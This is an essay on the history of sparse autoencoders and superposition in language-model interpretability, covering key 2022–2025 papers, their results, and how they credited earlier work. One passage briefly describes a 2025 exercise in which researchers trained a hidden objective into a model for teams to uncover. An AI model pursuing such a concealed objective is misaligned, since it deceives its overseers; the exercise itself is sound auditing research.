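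Bricken and colleagues later gave the most substantial answer to how the superposition hypothesis differs from disentanglement research. Disentanglement research generally looks for about as many factors as dimensions, or fewer, whereas under the superposition hypothesis there are more features than dimensions. This difference affects which methods can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the axes gives each feature its own axis. If the layer instead represents three features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), no rotation can do this, because a plane has only two axes. Separating the three features requires an assumption such as sparsity.

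*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes the same point about disentanglement methods, which nearly always assume a small number of important factors. The post describes its search for exceptions as shallow. The first version of Elhage and colleagues' paper, published months before Casper's criticism, already had a section on disentanglement. It cites Bengio and colleagues and suggests that superposition may be a major reason why disentanglement is difficult.

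### How much of the charge survives

The charge is strongest for "polysemantic", which describes much the same situation as "entangled". Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. For example, a small network can multiply x by y using the squares of x + y and x − y. Its neurons will then seem to mix two inputs, even though there are only two features to represent. In such cases a change of axes is enough to separate the features, and disentanglement methods may well apply.

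"Superposition" refers to one possible cause of mixed neurons and leads to predictions that "entanglement" does not. Nobody in the exchange pointed to an earlier entanglement experiment in which a network switched from dropping features to overlapping them as sparsity rose. The claim that this work merely renamed entanglement is therefore wrong about the 2022 paper.

The complaint about isolation was fair in 2023, even though the section on disentanglement shows that Elhage and colleagues knew the other literature existed. Since then the groups have moved closer. Casper and several Anthropic researchers co-authored the 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ask whether sparse autoencoders separate known concepts, as disentanglement researchers ask of their own models. They object that researchers usually evaluate one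 concept at a time, as if concepts varied independently, and call for tests with several concepts at once.

Casper could have made a stronger case by citing different predecessors. Arora and colleagues had already described word embeddings using more atoms than dimensions, and researchers on vector symbolic architectures had been computing with more vectors than dimensions for decades. Both are closer to superposition than disentanglement is, and the first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* mentioned neither.

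## What the sparse autoencoder papers of 2022 and 2023 did

Elhage and colleagues listed dictionary learning as one possible way to find a network's features but did not try it on a language model. Over the next thirteen months, three groups did, using sparse autoencoders.

| Work | Language model | Activations | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, December 2022 | Six layers, 256 numbers per token | MLP layers | Recovery of planted features in artificial data |
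| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Mainly the residual stream | Automated scores and edits |
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | One layer | An MLP layer with 512 neurons | Human and automated scores, edits, comparison of two models |

### Recovering planted features

A sparse autoencoder can rebuild its input well and still have the wrong atoms, as in the earlier example of the vector (1, 1). Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture therefore began with artificial data. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made each data vector by adding a few of them, each multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Some directions occurred more often than others, and some tended to occur together.

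To score a learned dictionary, they found the learned atom closest in cosine similarity to each true direction, then averaged those similarities. For example, if the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learned atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the best matches have cosines of 1 and 0.8, so the score is 0.9. In 256 dimensions, a dictionary of 512 random atoms would score only about 0.2.

Autoencoders with one to eight times as many atoms as true directions recovered the directions almost completely when the L1 penalty was in the right range. For a dictionary of the right size, any penalty coefficient λ from about 0.03 to 0.3 worked. Larger dictionaries needed stronger penalties.

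Olshausen and Field had already run this kind of test in 1996, recovering patterns they had planted, and Lewicki and Sejnowski had recovered more directions than their data had dimensions. Conjecture's researchers were surprised that such a simple autoencoder could pass the test. But their artificial vectors were exact sparse sums of fixed directions, as the method assumes, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations have this structure.

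They also looked for signs of success that don't require knowing the true directions. On the artificial data, units began to die when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Reconstruction error stayed flat over the range of good penalties and then jumped. Dictionaries of different sizes agreed best when the smaller one was the right size, because correct dictionaries all contain the same directions and incorrect ones can differ in many ways. Arora and colleagues had compared repeated runs for a similar purpose.

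On the six-layer language model, these signs looked too different to support a conclusion. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead units in the layer that Conjecture presented as typical, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different atoms. The researchers offered "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features in a model with 256 numbers per token. Sharkey later regretted giving a figure, because many readers made too much of it, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. The researchers had also mistakenly divided the penalty by the number of atoms, which made good settings harder to find.

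The report therefore contributed a promising result on artificial data, published early so that others could build on it. By Sharkey's own estimate, it sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months.

### Scoring atoms in Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, and each run took less than an hour on one graphics card. They measured how interpretable the atoms were with a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced for neurons a few months earlier. GPT-4 described each atom from five passages that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the atom's activation on each token of ten other passages, half of them strongly activating and half chosen at random. The atom's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The later GPT-4o test on GPT-2 Small used a similar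 procedure.

The atoms in one dictionary are in arbitrary order, and the first five scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The atom that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W and words beginning with it. GPT-4 described the atom that scored −0.11 as "actions performed by a subject or object", which did not help predict its activation.

For each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream, Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 atoms with single dimensions, random directions, principal components and directions from independent component analysis. The atoms scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, even though it had trained on only about 4 million vectors, and in the final layer the atoms scored barely higher than the alternatives. They suggest that late features may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the next word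 than by the text that activates them. The scoring procedure does not show GPT-4 a feature's effect on the next word.

They checked two ways in which the comparison might have been unfair. First, an autoencoder's unit is inactive below a threshold, whereas a principal component is active on half of all inputs. When they allowed only a fixed number of components to be active at once, the atoms lost only a small part of their lead. Second, they had GPT-3.5 predict activations on random passages only. All scores were much lower, but the atoms stayed ahead.

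Dictionaries with fewer atoms than the layer has dimensions were about as interpretable as overcomplete ones, so high interpretability scores are no evidence that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In the MLP layers, so many units stopped activating that Cunningham and colleagues could not reliably get an overcomplete dictionary.

### Changing a name and closing a bracket

Cunningham and colleagues then tested whether the atoms affect what the model predicts. They used a task called indirect object identification, in which the model completes text such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The right answer is "Bob", or "Vanessa" if that name replaces "Bob" in the first sentence.

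They ran Pythia-410M on both versions and computed the sparse codes at one layer. Then they ran the original version again and replaced each activation vector x at that layer with

x + Σⱼ (fⱼ′ − fⱼ) dⱼ

where fⱼ is the coefficient of atom j in the original version and fⱼ′ is its coefficient in the changed version. The sum covers only a chosen set of atoms. If these atoms carry the information about the name, the model should now predict "Vanessa".

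At layer 11, changing a few atoms moved the predictions closer to the target than changing the same number of principal components, and the edits were smaller. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. But with the sparsest dictionaries, the predictions could not get as close to the target however many atoms were changed, because these dictionaries had lost more of the original information.

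Other researchers had already swapped the activations of neurons and attention heads between sentences, but none of the earlier dictionary-learning work on language models described above had done this with atoms. The evidence comes from one task, and principal components are a weak baseline because there is little reason to expect them to match single concepts. Independent component analysis, which had scored best among the alternatives, would have been a stronger baseline.

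They also studied individual atoms. Removing one that responds to certain apostrophes mainly lowered the probability of a following "s". Other atoms responded to the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". In the last layer of Pythia-70M, they found an atom that predicts a closing bracket. They removed each atom of the previous layer in turn, measured how far the bracket atom's activation fell, and repeated this for the atoms with the largest effect. This produced a small causal tree going back through the layers. Olah and colleagues had traced such circuits between neurons in 2020, and Yun and colleagues had followed single atoms through BERT without intervening on them.

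The dictionaries left out a lot of the information in the activations. Replacing the activations of one layer in Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so this is a serious loss. Yun and colleagues had reported no such figure for BERT.

### Eight billion vectors from one small layer

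Bricken and colleagues studied a much simpler model more thoroughly. Their transformer had one layer, so a feature in its MLP layer affects the output almost directly. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, took 8 billion activation vectors from its 512 MLP neurons, and learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. None of the earlier work described above on dictionary learning in language models had used this much data. Most of their detailed results concern one dictionary with 4,096 atoms.

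They had first hoped to avoid the problem by training language models without superposition. Forcing very few neurons to be active at once did remove superposition, but the neurons still mixed unrelated features. To see why, suppose there are four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off.

- If the neuron is on only for A, the model is certain in that case and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
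- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that they had to decompose the activations after training.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) first examined a few features that are easy to check by computer. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% at high activations and falls to 25% at the lowest. No single neuron matches this feature, and the most similar one responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

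### How good is a typical feature?

Since Bricken and colleagues had picked those features for being easy to analyse, they also needed a random sample. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Scores went up to 14 and reflected Jermyn's confidence in the interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the feature's effect on the output. Jermyn rated weak activations as well as strong ones. Across 412 ratings, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis.

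The difference is large, but it rests on the judgment of one person with a stake in the result. Subramanian and colleagues had already used human judges to score typical atoms for word vectors in 2017, though with the less demanding word intrusion test. Bricken and colleagues left out 460 of the 4,096 features (11%) because they were dead or active on fewer than one token in a million. Hardly any of the very rare features made sense.

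Automated tests agreed with the human ratings. Given only a description of a feature or neuron, Claude judged which tokens the feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The features might also have reflected only patterns in the text, and nothing that the model had learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of most of the others. The 2025 study of random transformers mentioned earlier nevertheless found broadly similar automated scores for trained and random networks. Both findings can be right, because a feature that responds to one token is easy to describe and so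 scores well. A good automated score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is interesting.

### Effects on the output

The autoencoder isn't trained on the model's output, so if a feature that responds to Arabic also makes the model predict Arabic, the autoencoder wasn't trained to produce that effect. Bricken and colleagues removed such a feature by subtracting its coefficient times its direction from the activation vector, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed features at a high value and generated text with the model, the text matched their interpretations of those features.

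Goh had edited the hidden vectors of image-generating networks in a similar way in 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues had published their interventions a few weeks before. But for Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues also defined the feature precisely, showed its effect on the output, and searched for a neuron that might do the same. Together, this evidence makes their interpretation one of the best-supported of any atom up to that time.

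Features in a one-layer model have no later MLP layer to connect to, but they can still influence each other through the text the model writes. For example, one feature responds to words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, while another responds to underscores and makes capitals more likely. Together they can produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE.

To estimate how much of the layer the 4,096 features capture, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with reconstructions from those features. This raised the model's loss by 21% of the increase caused by deleting the activations, so they say the features recover 79% of the loss. The dictionary with 131,072 atoms recovered 94.5%. They warn that such figures may mislead, because the remaining few per cent could depend on a very large number of rare features.

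Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the core results on another one-layer model. A significant fraction of the features were interpretable, but more than half were extremely rare. Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

### One feature becomes many

Larger dictionaries tend to divide features into more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. A dictionary with 512 atoms had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a dictionary with 4,096 atoms had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third seemed to have no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers would probably not have thought to look for this feature, so it shows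 what a method without labels can find.

Features for individual words also split. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly respond to "the", each in a different context. The feature for "the" in machine-learning texts makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

Arora and colleagues had already found that 2,000 atoms were too few to separate all the senses in WordNet. But splitting is a bigger problem for a network than for a list of senses. If the model represents "the" and "machine learning" as two separate features, an atom for their combination is an artefact of the L1 penalty, like the merged atom (0.71, 0.71) in the earlier example. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think the model itself uses combined features to some extent, because a combined feature allows sharper predictions than adding up two general ones.

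*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) conjectures that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarize that set more coarsely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this by training a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first. The second autoencoder broke many of them down further. For example, an atom for "Einstein" became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Splitting features by enlarging the dictionary therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more basic units.

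### The same features in another model

To test whether features were specific to one training run, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting point and learned a dictionary for it. For each feature in the first model, they found the feature in the second with the most strongly correlated activations over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way.

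Yixuan Li and colleagues matched neurons between separately trained image networks in 2015, but matching dictionary atoms from two language models was new. The comparison with neurons slightly favours the features, because each feature has 4,096 candidates for a match and each neuron has only 512. Both models also processed the same kind of text, so some agreement could come from the text alone. Comparing two models with shuffled weights would have shown how much.

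Two features can activate similarly but affect the model's output differently. The activations of the two Arabic features correlate at 0.91, but their effects on the probabilities of all tokens correlate at only 0.23. Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the difference to interference, which changes the scores of tokens that were very unlikely anyway. The effects agreed much better when they counted only the tokens that actually came next.

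A later result makes features look less universal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,072 atoms on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's random initialization. Only 30% of the features were shared. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, like those of 2023, were more stable than the newer TopK ones. Since the model was the same each time, the differences must come from the autoencoders.

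### Millions of atoms

In 2023 it was unclear whether the method would work on large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published by Anthropic in May 2024, showed that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms, with fewer than 300 active on a typical token. In the largest, 65% of the atoms were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones.

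Many features were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Setting it to ten times its highest normal value made Claude describe itself as the bridge. Another responds to many kinds of errors in computer code, but not to a spelling mistake in an English sentence. Forcing its value up made Claude invent an error message for correct code, and forcing it down made Claude answer as if faulty code worked.

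The paper also included a small comparison with a simpler method, which finds a direction by subtracting the activations for one or a few negative examples from those for positive examples. The researchers could not interpret these directions, and in most cases could not steer the model with them. But they had given the simpler method only the few examples they had used to find the feature, and they left open whether the advantage would matter in practice.

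OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* followed in June 2024 with 16 million atoms for GPT-4, of which only 7% were dead. It also showed that the usual measure, recovered loss, can overstate the quality of a reconstruction. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. Recovered loss compares the reconstruction with deleting the residual stream, which does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well. Deleting a single MLP layer does less damage, so the 79% for the one-layer model is probably less inflated. OpenAI's researchers added that many features, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic.

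### Losing to simple baselines

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoders do better than the alternatives on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising whether a text has a certain property. It compared classifiers that use a few atoms with ordinary ones, such as logistic regression on the full activation vector. The researchers deliberately included conditions in which a sparse code ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve results.

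Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in March 2025. When detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a simple linear classifier generalized better to new kinds of data than classifiers based on atoms, and the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. A trained classifier also initially outperformed the existing autoencoders on the synthetic benchmark that Claude Opus 4.6 worked on.

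Autoencoders also did badly at steering. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that asking a model to bring up a concept worked better than any method that edits its activations, and that autoencoders were not competitive even among those methods. The choice of atom explains part of this. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) showed that the atoms that respond to a concept are often not the ones that produce it, and that selecting atoms by their effect on the output makes steering two to three times as effective.

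These tests all start from a concept already chosen, and most of the rival methods also need labelled examples or a written instruction. Finding something unexpected, like the base64 strings that encode text, is a different task. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, teams had to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Some succeeded with the help of tools that included autoencoders, but the exercise did not show how much the autoencoders contributed, since the teams could also use other methods.

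Bricken and colleagues set out to show an autoencoder "compellingly succeeding" at extracting interpretable features from superposition and enabling basic circuit analysis. They did not claim it would beat a trained classifier, so its losing to one doesn't refute them. Their features are still far easier to interpret than neurons, and the effects of the features they examined match their descriptions of them.

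The words "from superposition" are less justified, because they imply that the autoencoder finds features the network uses. If a dictionary contained the network's own feature for a concept, a classifier could rely on that one atom and should need very few examples to find it. The tests with scarce and mislabelled data could have shown this benefit, but autoencoders had no consistent advantage. The networks may not represent the tested concepts as single features. In that case, however, the failure to find them should also have hurt the ordinary classifiers less than the sparse ones, and a dictionary's user would have no way to tell a missing feature from a concept the network never had.

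## Who cited whom, and how accurately

The papers that brought sparse autoencoders into interpretability all cite Olshausen and Field. Those published before October 2023 hardly mention earlier research on word vectors, although it is much closer to their own work.

The table covers six predecessors. "Described" means the citing paper includes at least a clause on what the earlier work did, and "cited" means it only refers to the work. "Absent" means the work appears in neither the text nor the references. Anthropic's web articles give most references as numbers, so a work marked "not named" may still be cited by number.

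| Text | Olshausen and Field | Faruqui | Arora | Subramanian (SPINE) | Yun | Berend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, September 2022 | Cited | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Elhage and colleagues, revised version | Described | Not named | Described | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Conjecture, December 2022 | Cited | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
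| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 preprint | Described | Absent | Absent | Absent | Described | Absent |
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Cited | Described | Described | Described | Described | Not named |
| Anthropic's news posts, 2023 and 2024 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

None of these authors reports using a predecessor's method as a baseline. In their abstract, Cunningham and colleagues write that their features pinpoint the causes of a behaviour "to a finer degree than previous decompositions", but the only earlier decomposition in that experiment was principal component analysis. They knew about Yun and colleagues' dictionary, which also decomposed the residual stream. For the interpretability scores, they added independent component analysis as a baseline. One of them explained in the comments under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly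 Interpretable Directions in Language Models* that they had found no working GPU version, so this baseline got 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders.

Bricken et al. tried several classic methods but reported no figures for them, so readers in 2023 couldn't tell whether the autoencoder was better than the methods it replaced, or by how much. O'Neill et al. and Valentin et al. made such comparisons in 2024 and 2025, with mixed results.

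### Two versions of *Toy Models of Superposition*

In the September 2022 text, Elhage and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for the idea that many features of the natural world are sparse. They describe the strategy of finding an overcomplete set of directions in a trained network as "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem" and give no reference. Their related-work section has long passages on compressed sensing and neural coding, but none on sparse coding.

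Elhage and colleagues trace the idea of superposition in neural networks to the study of polysemantic neurons and to the 2019 paper on storing several models in one set of weights. Yubei Chen and Olshausen co-wrote both that paper and the 2021 paper on BERT. Elhage and colleagues missed the BERT paper, although it was closer to their topic.

Their first example of features as directions is the arithmetic of word vectors, such as "king" − "man" + "woman". They cite Tomas Mikolov and colleagues for it and add, as a caution, a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg on sparse word representations. But they missed the branch of word-vector research that used sparse coding.

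Elhage and colleagues later revised the web version, thanking Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for referring them to related work "we originally missed". They also acknowledged Arora and colleagues, credited Gabriel Goh with extending that group's idea to other kinds of vectors, and added a section on sparse coding. At least part of this revision must date from before October 2023, because Bricken and colleagues refer readers to it for sparse coding and vector symbolic architectures, and the original had no section on either.

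The revision also changed how they presented their own contribution. In 2022 they wrote that earlier interpretability papers had "speculated" about superposition. They changed this to "considered" and acknowledged that assuming something like superposition had already helped others find interpretable structure. They then added that the toy networks contribute something further, because sparse structure in superposition is the "ground truth" in these networks and not just a useful description after the fact. This is a reasonable response to newly discovered predecessors, since it credits them and makes the remaining claim more precise.

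The one slip in their new history is that it presents methods based on gradient descent and autoencoders as more recent than the classic algorithms. Olshausen and Field already used gradient descent to adjust their atoms, and Ranzato and colleagues' learned encoder dates from 2006, the same year as K-SVD.

The copy on the preprint server arXiv is still the uncorrected 2022 text. Cunningham and colleagues cite that copy, so readers who follow their reference find a history of superposition that leaves out Arora and colleagues.

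### A shared reading list

Conjecture's researchers cite Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and two works from signal processing. For theory, they cite a textbook by John Wright and Yi Ma and a 2022 result from disentanglement research showing that autoencoders can recover the true features under constraints including sparsity and non-negativity. They had therefore read at least some of the literature that Casper accused the safety community of renaming. They introduce the sparse autoencoder as "one of the simplest and most scalable methods" of sparse coding. This makes it clear that they didn't invent it, but they don't say who did.

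Cunningham and colleagues cite similar work, which is unsurprising because Lee Sharkey worked on both projects. Both groups cite Olshausen and Field as well as Wright and Ma, and neither mentions sparse coding of word vectors. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the BERT paper, a 2006 paper on faster sparse coding algorithms and a theoretical paper on overcomplete dictionaries.

They even cite a 1975 paper by Kunihiko Fukushima for the function that sets negative values to zero, but for the sparse autoencoder itself they cite only Conjecture's report. They do not cite Ranzato, Kavukcuoglu, Gregor, Makhzani or Ng's lecture notes. This gap may matter more than any in the table, because the one-pass encoder is what separates the method from older dictionary learning.

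They describe their predecessors accurately. They state that "a limited number of previous works" had learned such dictionaries in pretrained models, "including" those of Yun and colleagues and Conjecture. They don't present this list as complete, so omitting Berend doesn't make it wrong. They then mention similar methods in "other domains", singling out the visual cortex, though word vectors would have been a closer example in subject and time.

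Conjecture's researchers cite chapter 3 of Wright and Ma's textbook for a proof that L1 minimisation can recover the true features. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same book for the claim that reconstruction with an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data. But that chapter covers finding a sparse code when the dictionary is already known, and a sparse autoencoder also has to learn the dictionary, so the chapter supports less than these citations suggest.

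### The fullest account

Bricken and colleagues give by far the most complete credit. They note that their decomposition "is not new" and place their work in "a longer tradition of using dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders". They then go through this tradition by name:

- Faruqui and colleagues and Arora and colleagues found linear structure in word embeddings with sparse coding.
- Subramanian and colleagues did something similar with a sparse autoencoder.
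- Zhang and colleagues used dictionary learning, and Panigrahi and colleagues used a topic model.
- Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer.

These short descriptions are correct, except that nobody has confirmed that Yun and colleagues' dictionary was undercomplete. They also mention that a sparse autoencoder for word embeddings already existed, which is the most important fact for credit.

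Bricken and colleagues describe two other works less accurately. They write that Conjecture's researchers applied autoencoders to a one-layer transformer and identified a large set of features. The transformer had six layers, and the researchers thought their results were inconclusive. The error about the number of layers may come from the main plots in Conjecture's report, which are for "layer 1". Bricken and colleagues also list Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder under disentanglement, although it is a direct ancestor of the 2023 method.

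The list of papers on word vectors in *Towards Monosemanticity* closely resembles the one in *Word Equations*, by its co-author Templeton. Bricken, another co-author, had already supplied missing references for *Toy Models of Superposition*. The citations probably improved between 2022 and 2023 because these two people were on the team.

Most of this credit comes late in a very long article. The introduction mentions "a significant amount of prior work" on dictionary learning, but the only researchers it names in that area are Cunningham and colleagues. A reader who stops there could easily conclude that the approach was a few weeks old.

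### Did Anthropic get the autoencoder from Conjecture?

SPINE preceded both groups, but there is still a question of credit between them, and the participants describe it differently.

Bricken and colleagues write that the other researchers "independently investigated the sparse autoencoder approach" after reading *Toy Models of Superposition*. They add that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", because Anthropic was exploring it only as one of several options. In a later comment under Conjecture's report, Sharkey wrote that two parallel projects, Anthropic's and the one by Cunningham and colleagues, had "used the method identified in the post".

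Another comment under the report is better evidence because it predates both papers. In it, an Anthropic researcher called the report great work and said Anthropic had been working on "very similar things", also training autoencoders by gradient descent to find sparse codes. The team had tried this on synthetic data and on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The researcher added that Anthropic hadn't yet looked at Conjecture's three ways of judging a dictionary without knowing the true directions.

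So Anthropic was probably already using autoencoders when the report appeared. The report may still have led Anthropic's researchers to prioritize the approach, and it gave them new ways to check their results. This fits the wording of Bricken and colleagues, who credit Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on the approach, not with inventing it.

The reviewer who had confused the order of the papers now calls the Conjecture report an early paper that Anthropic "then built on". The order is now correct, but "built on" makes Anthropic's work sound more dependent on the report than the Anthropic researcher's comment suggests.

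### From papers to summaries

Anthropic's news posts contain much less of this history. The October 2023 post mentions earlier efforts in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics, and the May 2024 post describes dictionary learning as a technique borrowed from classical machine learning. The posts don't claim that Anthropic invented the mathematics, but they omit other people's earlier work applying the technique to word vectors and to BERT.

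Leaving out the six papers is normal for a short announcement, but readers then miss the part of the history that bears most on novelty. The phrase "borrowed from classical machine learning" suggests that an old general technique was applied directly to Anthropic's language models, when several groups had taken intermediate steps.

The technical papers of 2024 give better credit to earlier work, at least in places. *Scaling Monosemanticity* mentions Yun and colleagues' work, and OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* cites Makhzani and Frey in its abstract.

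A paper can also credit earlier work inaccurately without giving it less credit. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* lists Olshausen and Field and three later groups as having used autoencoders, though none of them did. The list obscures how old sparse coding is and how searching for a code differs from computing it with an encoder.

These errors could spread because many researchers now use the method for other purposes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites papers on document retrieval, refusing harmful requests, removing knowledge from a model and interpreting its reasoning, among others. Researchers who need a tool for one of these tasks are likely to cite the 2023 papers and may have little reason to look for earlier work.

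### An outside reader before Anthropic's results

The BERT paper by Yun and colleagues wasn't hard to find. In an informal note, probably from 2023, credwood wrote that Anthropic's public results were so far limited to toy models, and that "the most promising work in this area" had come from Yun and colleagues. The note ends by calling their paper, code and website together the most promising work to date in mechanistic interpretability.

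credwood also tried to build on the work. The adapted code could learn dictionaries for GPT-style models, including from the vectors between a layer's attention heads and its MLP. The idea was that this might help to separate patterns within a sentence from longer ones, which Yun and colleagues had sorted by hand. credwood also suggested tracking how the factors change while a model is being trained. But credwood didn't have the computing power to train a dictionary for GPT, and hoped that a laboratory with more resources would continue the work.

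The note is one person's favorable opinion of the BERT paper, and it doesn't test the paper's claims on another model. But it shows that someone following Anthropic's research from outside could find the paper, understand why it mattered and get its code working. Anthropic's researchers could have done the same in 2022.

### Why the research on words went missing

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, offer a general explanation. They describe how an interpretability community grew up within natural language processing, and how a separate "mechanistic" community then formed alongside it. They distinguish four meanings of the word:

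- In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research makes claims about cause and effect inside a model.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research on a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is the work of the newer community.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is all interpretability research.

Yun and colleagues' work is mechanistic in the broad technical sense, and credwood counted it as such. But Yun and colleagues came from sparse coding and machine learning and published at a workshop on language processing, so their work isn't mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense. Someone who equates the field with its newer community could easily overlook it.

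The table fits this account, since the works missing before October 2023 are mostly about language, while neuroscience and signal processing are well represented. But a divide between communities can't fully explain the omissions, because Elhage and colleagues did cite other research on word vectors. There are also omissions among academics, as when Yun and colleagues did not cite Berend's work on BERT.

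Differences in vocabulary only partly explain the gaps in citation. The full title of the BERT paper includes both "dictionary learning" and "linear superposition", terms that Anthropic's researchers also used. Arora and colleagues' abstract also describes word senses as being in linear superposition, so a search for "superposition" could have found both papers. Vocabulary may have made Faruqui and colleagues' work and SPINE harder to find, since they discuss interpretable dimensions and linguistic categories.

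People may have overlooked Yun and colleagues because workshop papers usually get less attention than papers at major conferences. But none of the authors in the table mentions Berend's paper, which appeared at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Cunningham and colleagues did find the workshop paper. Its famous co-authors, Olshausen and LeCun, and the mention of transformers in its title may have helped.

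Where the newer researchers published probably mattered more. Anthropic and Conjecture both published their work online, so no conference reviewer could ask for missing references. Conjecture had a policy of releasing "quick, scrappy results", as Sharkey later put it, and its report appeared three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*. Cunningham and colleagues went through peer review at ICLR, but their preprint had been public for months before the conference.

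Publishing online also has an advantage over publishing at a conference, because authors can add to an article afterwards. Elhage and colleagues invited comments from other researchers and printed them with the article. Fred Zhang, a theory student at Berkeley, commented on their measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets. He pointed out that if the directions are well spread out, this measure is roughly the "leverage score", a standard quantity in numerical linear algebra. Leverage scores add up to the number of dimensions that the vectors span, which explains a pattern Elhage and colleagues had noticed in their results. In the pentagon, for example, five features with 2/5 of a dimension each add up to 2.

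The advice to start projects before reading much of the literature could explain some omissions by newcomers. One co-author on the Cunningham paper admitted not knowing the earlier work. The advice is a poor explanation for omissions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which has a long related-work section that covers several fields in detail.

The coverage of those fields seems to depend on whom the authors knew. For the 2022 version, Elhage and colleagues thank Alex Dimakis, Piotr Indyk and Dan Yamins for advice on connections to their areas of expertise. Dimakis and Indyk have worked on compressed sensing and Yamins on neuroscience, and the article covers both subjects at length. References to the missing work on superposition came through Bricken and Narayan, and Templeton already knew the research on word vectors. Cunningham and colleagues' reading list overlapped heavily with that of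 an earlier project that Sharkey worked on. This evidence is circumstantial, but personal contacts fit the pattern in the table better than vocabulary or venue prestige does. They would also explain why the fullest account still omits Berend, if nobody on the team knew that paper.
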